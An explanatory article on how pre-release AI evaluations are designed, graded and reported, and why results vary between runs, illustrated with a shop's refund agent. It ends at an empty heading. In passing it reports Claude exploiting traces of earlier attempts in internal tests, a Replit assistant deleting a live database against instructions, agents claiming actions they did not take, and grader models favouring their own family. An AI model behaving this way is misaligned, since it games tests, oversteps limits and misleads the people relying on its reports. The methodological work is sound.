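# Pre-release evaluation of AI systems: why a single good result is not evidence of reliability

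## What a test before release is asked to show

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI system before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Testers give the system a set of tasks, grade its performance, and use the scores to help decide whether it is good and safe enough to release. Developers run these tests themselves and also have outsiders, including government bodies and non-profit groups, test their systems. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, are expanding this outside testing, and that there are questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

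Testers have different purposes, such as finding out whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network or whether a shop can let it handle payments unsupervised. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure before they run anything. The order matters because the same score can be strong evidence for one conclusion and almost none for another.

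### The parts of a test

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to decide refund requests. An agent is a language model that can use software tools and take several steps by itself. When a customer writes in, the agent checks who she is, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and either pays or declines.

The *system* is everything the shop would switch on: the model, its written instructions, the tools for looking up orders and sending payments, and safeguards such as a cap on any single refund. It also includes the *harness*, the software that presents tasks to the model, runs its tools and records what happens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and harness together. If the shop raises the cap or rewrites the instructions, it has a different system, even with the same model.

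A *task* is one problem with a stated standard of success. For example, a customer wants a refund for an 80-dollar kettle that arrived twelve days ago, and the shop gives refunds within thirty days. The agent succeeds if it confirms her identity, refunds exactly 80 dollars and closes the ticket. Each try is an *attempt*, and the *grader* is the program, person or other model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic describes a similar task in which a program checks the records for the payment and a second model reads the conversation to judge whether the agent explained itself clearly. The records check matters because an agent can write that the refund is on its way without having sent any money, and a grader that reads only the message will count that as a success.

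A *run* is one attempt at every task in the set. If the set has 100 refund requests and the agent gets 92 right, its *score* for the run is 92%. Testers use this score to estimate pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks.

In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an agent for refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on its airline tasks and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations.

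A score is only as reliable as the grading behind it. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how some of the company's models scored exactly zero, meaning no bias, on a test for social stereotypes. A colleague then asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not.

### From the score to the customers

Suppose the shop has avoided that sort of trouble and all 92 successes were real. It still knows only how the system did on 100 test attempts, and it wants to know how the system will do with next month's customers. Getting from the test result to that prediction takes four inferences, and each can fail even if the others hold.

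The first inference is from one attempt at a task to the success rate on that task. Models vary in their output, so the agent may refund the kettle on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday with nothing changed. The shop needs to know what share of attempts would succeed if the agent faced the same request over and over. A run includes only one attempt per task, so the shop can't tell from it whether the agent always fails on the same 8 requests or has an 8% chance of failing on any of the 100. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the difference matters because failures on a fixed set of tasks permit a targeted remedy. The shop could send those 8 kinds of request to its staff, but that wouldn't work if the failures fell on different requests each time. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks will show which agent it has.

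The next step is to generalize from the tested tasks to all tasks of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy carry more uncertainty, because a different 100 requests would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the test questions but not across the wider universe. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are roughly a fair sample of that universe. If two employees wrote them from memory, the score generalizes only to the requests those two people would have thought of.

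A larger sample of the same requests won't show whether test results hold under real conditions, which evaluators call the question of *external validity*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly distinguishes extrapolation from generalization, which infers a model's expected error on a benchmark from its observed error on that same benchmark. Real customers argue, lie, and send attachments. Suppose the agent handles 99% of typed requests correctly but only 60% of requests with a photographed receipt, and the test had no photographs in it. If one real request in ten has a photograph, the success rate in use is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. Although the test accurately measured performance on typed requests, the agent makes about five mistakes per hundred requests in use, where the test gave reason to expect one.

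Last, the shop has to show that its test result holds for the version it releases. A developer may keep training the model, editing its instructions or adjusting its safeguards after the test, all under one product name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to record the model version, the company serving it, and whether the safeguards were on. Two rounds of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how results can change between versions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. A newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved state of the same model, finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it.

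Good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee good evidence for the whole. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical case from law. A model answers 90% of test questions correctly when the tester supplies the legal texts, and lawyers who review the drafts of a research tool catch 99% of its invented citations. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the finished memos are defective because the tool left out the controlling case, since neither study measured omissions. The same could happen with refunds. One study could show that a model applies refund rules well when given the order, and another that staff catch wrong amounts, yet the shop could still pay the wrong customers because neither study measured how often the agent pulls up the wrong order.

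In a shortcut that Reynolds calls replacement, the shop runs the exact version it means to release on a sample of its own recent requests and counts the wrong refunds. It then doesn't have to infer from a general benchmark how well the system handles refunds. It still has to collect enough attempts, because a single success is very little evidence of reliability.

### What one success is worth

In the kettle example, an agent that succeeds on its only attempt could still have a low true success rate on the task. The standard way to set a lower bound is to find the lowest rate that the result doesn't rule out. An agent with a 5% success rate would succeed on a single attempt 5% of the time, and an agent with a lower rate would do so less often, so the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is 5%. At this usual level of confidence, the shop can conclude only that the agent gets the kettle right at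 least one time in twenty.

A single success is some evidence of reliability, and comparing two possibilities shows how much. Say the shop knows that the agent is either 99% or 70% reliable on this task. A success has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, so it favours the higher reliability by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. If the shop thought the two equally likely beforehand, it should now put the probability of the higher reliability at 59%. After ten independent successes, the ratio is (0.99/0.70)^10, or about 32 to 1, and the probability is 97%.

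The attempts have to be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking through the history left by earlier attempts. Ten successes of that sort are weaker evidence than 32 to 1, and possibly not much stronger than one success.

The weight of a success as evidence also depends on which two success rates the shop is trying to tell apart. If the rates are 99% and 97%, one success favours the better agent by 1.02 to 1, and ten successes in ten attempts favour it by only 1.2 to 1. Ten successes are therefore weak evidence of whether a shop with 10,000 requests a month will get 100 mistakes or 300.

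The saying that a single good result is not evidence of reliability is strictly false, because a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is weak evidence. The saying is true in the sense that this evidence is far too weak to justify a decision about release. Princeton University says more carefully that a single successful run "does not establish reliability", because it may reflect luck.

### "Can" and "will every time"

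*Capability* is what a system can do at least sometimes, so a single success is enough to prove it. *Reliability* is how dependably the system behaves acceptably over repeated use, under the conditions of its use. The international standard that Princeton University quotes defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", which no single attempt could prove.

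Testers who look for dangerous abilities care about single successes because an attacker can often try again. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. A 30% success rate would make a refund agent useless, but it would give an attacker who makes ten independent attempts a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

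Even proof that a model can do something holds only for the conditions of the test. In AISI's test, the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

Failing a test is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. On the Cooling Tower test, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems. Sometimes the tester is at fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt gives little idea of what it could do with a better one.

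A single failure is more conclusive about reliability than a single success, because it refutes any claim that the system never fails. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The incident shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

A failure can also be much stronger evidence than a success. Suppose the refund agent is either 99% or 70% reliable. If its one attempt fails, the result favours 70% by 0.30/0.01, or 30 to 1, which is nearly as much as ten successes would favour 99%. Neither result is enough to estimate the success rate precisely. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is 95% after one failure, just as the lower bound is 5% after one success.

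Capability can also improve without a matching gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent from one run to the next as larger ones. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. For the shop, the risk depends on whether an employee checks each refund before the money goes out.

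## How a test is designed, run and reported

### The claim comes first

Before the shop writes any test questions, it should write down the claim it wants to support. "The refund agent is reliable" is too vague. A testable version would be that the agent, with no employee checking, makes the right decision and pays the right amount on at least 97% of requests like those of the last three months. The shop then knows which requests to sample and that staff mustn't correct the agent during the test.

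Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats AI safety tests as laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that supports. Somebody who can't name the capital of Laos unprompted may still pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of recall. A model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a scientist whose experiment has failed. The shop could make the same mistake by testing the model with a multiple-choice quiz on its refund policy. The quiz would measure whether the model recognises the right rule among four, but the shop's claim is that the model opens the right order and pays the right amount.

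NIST, the US standards agency, also starts with the purpose of the test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, which groups voluntary practices into three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) follows a similar order, from design to running to reporting.

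The NIST draft focuses on measuring capabilities, according to a passage quoted by Princeton University, and helps testers choose among existing benchmarks, while Anthropic's advice is about building tests for harm. The shop has to build its own test in any case, because no public benchmark contains its refund policy. A second NIST draft, from August 2026, may suit the shop better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for organisations that want assessments fitted to their own objectives.

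### Quality tests and safety tests

A quality test measures how well the agent does its job. A safety test, in Anthropic's definition, measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Some users make harmful requests, and others make innocent ones that could easily lead to harm by accident, such as asking for the right dose of a drug. The refund agent will get both kinds of request. A fraudster may send a forged receipt, and an honest customer may ask for her refund on a new card, just as a thief who had broken into her account would.

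A safety test has to count both the requests an AI wrongly grants and those it wrongly refuses. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a checklist for researchers who study how AI affects its users, calls these failures harmful compliance and overrefusal. If the shop counted only fraudulent refunds, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Some testers combine the two failures in one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, introduced a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the first because the harms are grave.

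A combined score can hide important differences between agents, though. Suppose the shop uses a weighted average in which refusing fraud counts twice as much as paying honest customers. One version of the agent refuses 95% of fraudulent requests but pays only 60% of honest ones, so it scores (2 × 95 + 60)/3, or 83.3. Another version refuses 80% of fraudulent requests and pays 90% of honest ones, and it also scores 83.3. An agent that refused every request would still score 66.7. The shop should therefore publish both rates, whether or not it also reports the average.

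Artificial Analysis also limits its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias where the right response depends on judgement. The shop can't avoid judgement, because many refund requests that look suspicious are honest.

The severity of mistakes matters as well as their number. Say one version of the agent pays six fraudulent claims of 20 dollars each, and another pays two of 900 dollars each. The second makes fewer mistakes but loses 1,800 dollars, against 120 for the first. Other harms, such as giving a customer's home address to a stranger, have no obvious price, and the shop should count them separately. Anthropic asks for cases at several levels of severity, with written criteria for each, so that testers can report each level separately.

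The NIST draft is more tentative here, describing the measurement of worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Princeton University urged NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, arguing that a few disastrous failures can be worse than many harmless ones. That seems right for refunds, and more so for any agent whose mistakes nobody can undo.

### Defining success

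The shop now has to turn "the right decision" into a rule that somebody else could apply. According to Anthropic's guide to testing agents, two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. If the shop gave twenty old requests to two of its managers, they might disagree about a customer who wrote 31 days after buying a toaster and 27 days after receiving it, because the policy allows thirty days but doesn't specify when they start. The shop has to settle that before a test can grade the agent on this request.

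The agent also needs to know everything the grader will check. Anthropic's guide describes a mistake by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. One safeguard is a reference solution for each task, a known correct result that every grader must accept. At the shop, an employee could complete each refund by hand in a copy of the order system. If the grader then rejects her work, the task or the grader is faulty.

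### Choosing the tasks

Since the claim is about the last three months, the shop draws 800 requests at random from that period. If one request in 200 is fraudulent, these will include only about four frauds, too few to learn much from. The shop therefore adds 100 fraudulent requests and 100 honest ones that look suspicious, such as one from a customer whose address doesn't match her order because she has moved. The 1,000 requests no longer have the same mix as real traffic, so a single percentage for all of them would mean little, and the shop has to report each group separately.

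The test includes honest lookalikes because a test with only fraud would push the shop towards an agent that trusts nobody. Anthropic balanced its tests for web search in its chatbot for a similar reason. It included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first sort could have encouraged the team to build an agent that searches for almost everything.

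Anthropic recommends different numbers of tasks for different purposes. Its agent guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects that a small test can detect. Its wellbeing checklist suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for simple single exchanges. Thirty tasks may be enough to show that a new instruction has broken the refund agent, but they are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

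The checklist also includes realistic conversations in which the risk rises or the context shifts. In a refund task, a customer might begin with a polite question about a lamp and, four messages later, insist that a manager has approved a 400-dollar refund. Testers often have a second model play the customer. Simulated customers may behave differently from real ones, so the shop should compare these conversations with its own records.

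The team has to hold back some of the tasks while it improves the agent. If it adjusts the instructions until the agent passes particular tasks, a high score on those tasks no longer shows how the agent will do on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, a tuning set for trying out prompts and settings, and a final set for the reported result. As a starting point, the Network suggests putting 70 to 80% of the tasks in the tuning set and 20 to 30% in the final one, but it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the shares. The shop has plenty of tasks and wants a precise final result, so it uses 5 for experiments, 195 for tuning and 800 for the final test. The final set has 640 ordinary requests, 80 fraudulent ones and 80 honest ones that look fraudulent.

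The shop also keeps the final tasks off the internet, because a model may learn published answers in training.

### Fixing the system and its surroundings

The team then fixes everything that could change the agent's behaviour, including its instructions, its tools and the cap on refunds. This includes the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before answering, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

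The right settings depend on the claim. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do will adjust the prompts and settings until it performs well, and the NIST draft includes this kind of optimisation among its design principles. The shop is making a claim about ordinary service, so it should test the settings it intends to pay for, even if a slower and more expensive setting would score higher. If the shop is comparing two models, it can tailor the prompt to each, but it must grade both the same way, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises.

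The Network also warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it. For a similar reason, Anthropic warns against testing a model through its programming interface when the claim is about a consumer chatbot. The shop should send its test requests through the same chat window customers will use, with the same safeguards switched on.

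Every attempt needs a fresh copy of the order records. Otherwise the agent refunds the kettle on its first attempt, and on the second it finds that the customer already has her money. Refusing a second refund would then be correct, but the grader would mark it as a failure.

### Building the grader

The shop uses a program to check the payment records and a second model to grade the conversation. The grading model needs written criteria and people to check a sample of its verdicts. Anthropic suggests grading each aspect of the conversation separately and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Anthropic's wellbeing checklist warns against having a model grade itself or another model from the same family, so the shop should use a grader from a different family.

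Anthropic generally prefers to grade the result rather than the path, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. A shop testing an agent on refunds should make at least one exception. If the agent pays the right customer without checking her identity, the shop should fail that attempt, because the agent was only right by luck. The shop doesn't need to grade whether the agent read the policy before or after opening the order.

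The rate of agreement between the model and the human graders can be misleading. Suppose employees read 100 conversations and find 5 bad ones. A grader that passes everything would agree with them 95% of the time and catch none of the 5. The shop should count how many bad conversations the grader catches and how many good ones it rejects. It may need to collect more bad conversations before it can measure how well the grader catches them.

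### Setting the threshold before the results

Before the final run, the shop decides how many times to attempt each task and what result would be good enough for release. The NIST draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Anthropic suggests averaging the scores from several attempts to reduce the effect of chance. Princeton University, whose researchers ran each task five times, wants NIST to make repeated attempts a basic requirement, so that testers can see whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Princeton's case is stronger when an agent will act unsupervised. The shop chooses five attempts per task, or 4,000 in all.

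The thresholds should come from what the shop can tolerate. One guide is the record of its employees: if they wrongly turn away 10% of honest customers who look suspicious, the shop might ask the agent to do no worse. Princeton points to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets for specific categories of consequence before it enters service. The shop can likewise set stricter limits for worse failures. Its plan, with the results it later gets, might look like this:

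| Group | Attempts | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests handled correctly | 3,200 | at least 97% | 3,130 (97.8%) |
| Fraudulent requests refused | 400 | at least 95% | 384 (96.0%) |
| Honest lookalikes paid | 400 | at least 90% | 344 (86.0%) |
| Refunds over 500 dollars to the wrong person | 4,000 | none | none |

The agent misses one of its four thresholds. If the shop hadn't written down the 90% threshold, somebody could now argue that 85% had always been the sensible figure, and this would be hard to disprove. The shop may still have good reasons to release the agent, perhaps with an employee handling the suspicious cases, but it would have to give those reasons openly.

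Fixing the number of runs in advance matters for the same reason. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing any one run. If its makers can run the test up to five times and report the best result, they have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting a pass to report, assuming the runs are independent. A reader who sees only the passing run can't tell that there were others.

Many sciences guard against such choices with preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods and objectives before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice for AI tests too. This includes having reviewers approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before the testers set up the model.

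### Running the test and reading the transcripts

The team starts with a small run. On the first five tasks it may find that the copied order records have no delivery dates, which would have spoiled all 4,000 attempts. The Network recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the test works, and labelling each run's records so that nobody later mistakes a trial for the final result. It also suggests comparing early results with any published scores, since a large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model badly.

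A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the messages, the tool calls and whatever the agent changed. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. The shop's staff should read successes as well as failures. If they read only the failures and correct those the grader marked unfairly, the score can only go up, because they never find the bad refunds that the grader passed. When they find a grading fault, they should regrade every attempt it could have affected.

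Some transcripts will also give the shop reason to question its scoring rules. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, although the result was better for the customer. The shop might welcome or strongly object to such a solution. It should still count the attempt as a failure in this test, because that was the rule, but it can change the rule for the next test.

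If the team now rewrites the instructions to help honest customers, the shop will need new tasks for its next final result. The team will have seen the original 800 and changed the agent in response, which makes them tuning tasks.

### What the report has to contain

The main claim should stay close to the measurement. The shop can write that this version of its agent, at these settings, handled 97.8% of attempts correctly on a random sample of ordinary requests from three months, and that it wrongly refused 14% of attempts on honest requests that looked suspicious. Saying that the agent is safe would go well beyond those results. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

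The NIST draft and Anthropic both encourage testers to share details, which conflicts with keeping tasks private. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and Anthropic asks for enough code, data or other information for a third party to reproduce the results. A shop that published its 800 tasks would expose its customers' business and couldn't safely use the tasks again. It could instead publish a few invented examples and let an outside tester see the real tasks in confidence.

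Another team that wants to repeat the test will need:

- the claim, and anything the test deliberately left out
- the exact model version, the company that served it and the dates of the runs
- the agent's instructions, tools, harness and safeguards, with the version of the test code
- the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and any limits on time or cost
- the tasks, or access to them, with an account of how the shop chose and divided them
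- the starting state of the order records, and whether the agent could reach the internet
- the grading code and criteria, the version of any model that graded or played a customer, and how well the grader agreed with people
- the number of attempts per task and the method of combining them into a score
- the thresholds, the date the shop set them and any later changes
- the results for each group and task, with their uncertainty, including any runs that the shop discarded and why
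- the transcripts, or the terms on which others may read them.

Even with all of this, the second team will probably get a somewhat different score. The model's output is partly random, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that it can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how providers batch requests. The simulated customers and the model that grades the conversations vary too, and a provider can change its configuration from one month to the next without changing the model's name. If the second team gets 97.1% on ordinary requests where the shop got 97.8%, it hasn't necessarily found a mistake. Both teams need to know how much the scores can differ when each has run the test correctly.

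## Why the same test gives different results

Several things can produce a gap between the shop's score and the second team's, starting with the way a language model writes.

### How a model chooses its next word

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, uses those probabilities to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. This random draw is called *sampling*.

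The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Say the refund agent has read about the kettle and is about to write either "approve", with a logit of 2, or "decline", with a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes "approve" 88% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

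Most draws are harmless, since it rarely matters whether the agent opens with "Hello" or "Hi". But each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own words, so a small difference early on can lead to a serious one later.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation

Even without random sampling, the same request often produces different answers. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

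Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234 and rounds to 1230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. The chips that run language models keep more digits but also add far more numbers, and the rounding still affects the last digits of the logits.

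He found that a language model's answers vary with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server handles together to save time. The software splits up its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one, so it adds the numbers in a different order. A common explanation had been that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but he found that when a model answers a request, the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. The shop's request might share a batch with three others at night and with fifty at noon. The server is deterministic in that an identical set of requests would get identical answers, but no customer controls what the others ask.

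These tiny differences usually have no effect, because one token scores well above the rest. When two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there.

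The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software ran slower, however, because it could no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

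*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips, like batch size, can change a model's answers at temperature 0. The problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering, since a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning. The second team's score could differ from the shop's because the provider had moved the model to newer chips.

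### What serving software offers in 2026

Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version of the fix for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. Its main open-source alternative, vLLM, also has a version. Operators have to enable the fix in both programs. vLLM's current documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as in beta and says it may reduce performance.

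Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a system vary widely. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when one request that needed deterministic output was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster approach, which controls the shape of each batch and produces 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant software. *EigenAI* (2026), written by the developers of the system it describes, reports an added delay of only about 1.8%. These tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate.

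The existing modes may not be fully deterministic either. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier work. Both vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced logits that didn't match. A mismatch need not change the answer, but it means that a tester can't assume that turning on the mode will make a test repeatable. A company that rents its model from a provider also can't turn the mode on unless the provider offers it.

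### Websites, time limits, simulated customers and graders

A model that always gives the same output for the same input could still get different scores, because an agent also responds to its surroundings. If the refund agent checks a delivery company's live website, the parcel may be "in transit" on the first attempt and "delivered" on the second. The company may also redesign the page between attempts. Testers can avoid this by running their own copy of the website.

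Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested AI agents on 23 real business programs, such as accounting and customer-records software, locking the version of each program and restoring the same data before every attempt. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1 on three attempts at the same personnel task. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Shi and colleagues attribute such differences to early choices, such as which program to open first, which can leave an agent with too few steps to recover. These are their most striking cases, but taking the best of three attempts raised scores by about 8 points across four models.

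Time limits introduce another kind of luck. If a test stops each attempt after ten minutes, a busy server can make a model fail a task it would otherwise have completed. A model's own speed can also affect its ranking. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) tested coding assistants and found that DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly tied with the more careful DeepSeek V4 Pro. Flash was more than twice as fast, which helped it finish more work in the time allowed. Kimi K2.6 came last, mainly because a fault in the provider's software garbled the model's instructions to its tools.

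Timeouts and server errors can reasonably be counted as failures or treated as invalid measurements and repeated. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, treats them as invalid and repeats the affected runs, which suits a claim about a model. The shop's claim is about the whole system, and a customer whose request times out still has no refund, so the shop should count timeouts as failures. The choice can matter a great deal. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others.

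Simulated customers add variation because the model that plays them also samples its responses. The same customer may give her order number in her first message on one attempt and only after two reminders on the next. Podivilov and colleagues give their simulated users temperaments, one relaxed and one mildly rude, but a temperament doesn't determine their exact words. The shop could script every message in advance, but the script would soon stop making sense if the agent asked an unexpected question.

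A model that grades conversations can also give the same conversation different grades. For this reason, the Jais Team, which develops Arabic-language models, ran its grading models without random sampling in *Jais 3* (2026). That removes the largest source of variation in the grader, but numerical variation remains. Replacing the grader can have a bigger effect. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of attempts, with one attempt in each pair made by each model. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of these, each judge picked its own family's model. They still agreed on which agent was better on average, so the choice of grader mattered most in close cases.

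### Sixty thousand attempts at the same tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the most thorough measurement of the size of these effects in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a real software problem and automated tests check the repair. They tested three models, each with two harnesses and at two temperatures (zero and the one its makers recommend), for 12 combinations. They ran each combination on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

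The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run falls from the average, here in percentage points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
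| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym harness scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0, so a tester who ran it once could have reported either figure. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one run per system. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that such a gain may be due to luck alone, and recommend several runs of each system when the expected difference is small.

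Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more consistent. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six comparisons and rose in the other four. This is strong evidence against using temperature 0 to reduce variation. It doesn't show that temperature 0 increases variation, because with only ten runs apiece, any one of the four increases could be due to chance.

Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower with one harness and 15 points lower with the other, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. A tester who chose temperature 0 to get a cleaner measurement of DeepSWE-preview would have measured a much worse system than the one its users get.

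Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent harness, the median was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Even the later split typically came within the first 1% of the text, so it could still affect almost the whole attempt.

In one case, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a program for building websites. Two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model went straight to the file it assumed was right, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, read more of the code and succeeded. Neither sentence was a mistake, and a tester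 who read only those two could hardly have guessed which attempt would fail.

All three models have freely available weights, and all the tasks were coding tasks, so the figures won't transfer directly to the refund agent. The agent's scores may vary less, since the higher-scoring configurations in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* were also steadier. But in that study, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations.

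Newer tests have found similar variation, though it doesn't always affect the ranking. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, the leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds. It came first every time, and the agents behind it only swapped places with near neighbours. Repeated runs in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) also left the leader in place but didn't establish the exact order below it. Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that beat another by 0.054 in a single run, helped by a large win on one task. After three more runs of each, the evidence no longer supported the lead.

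### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

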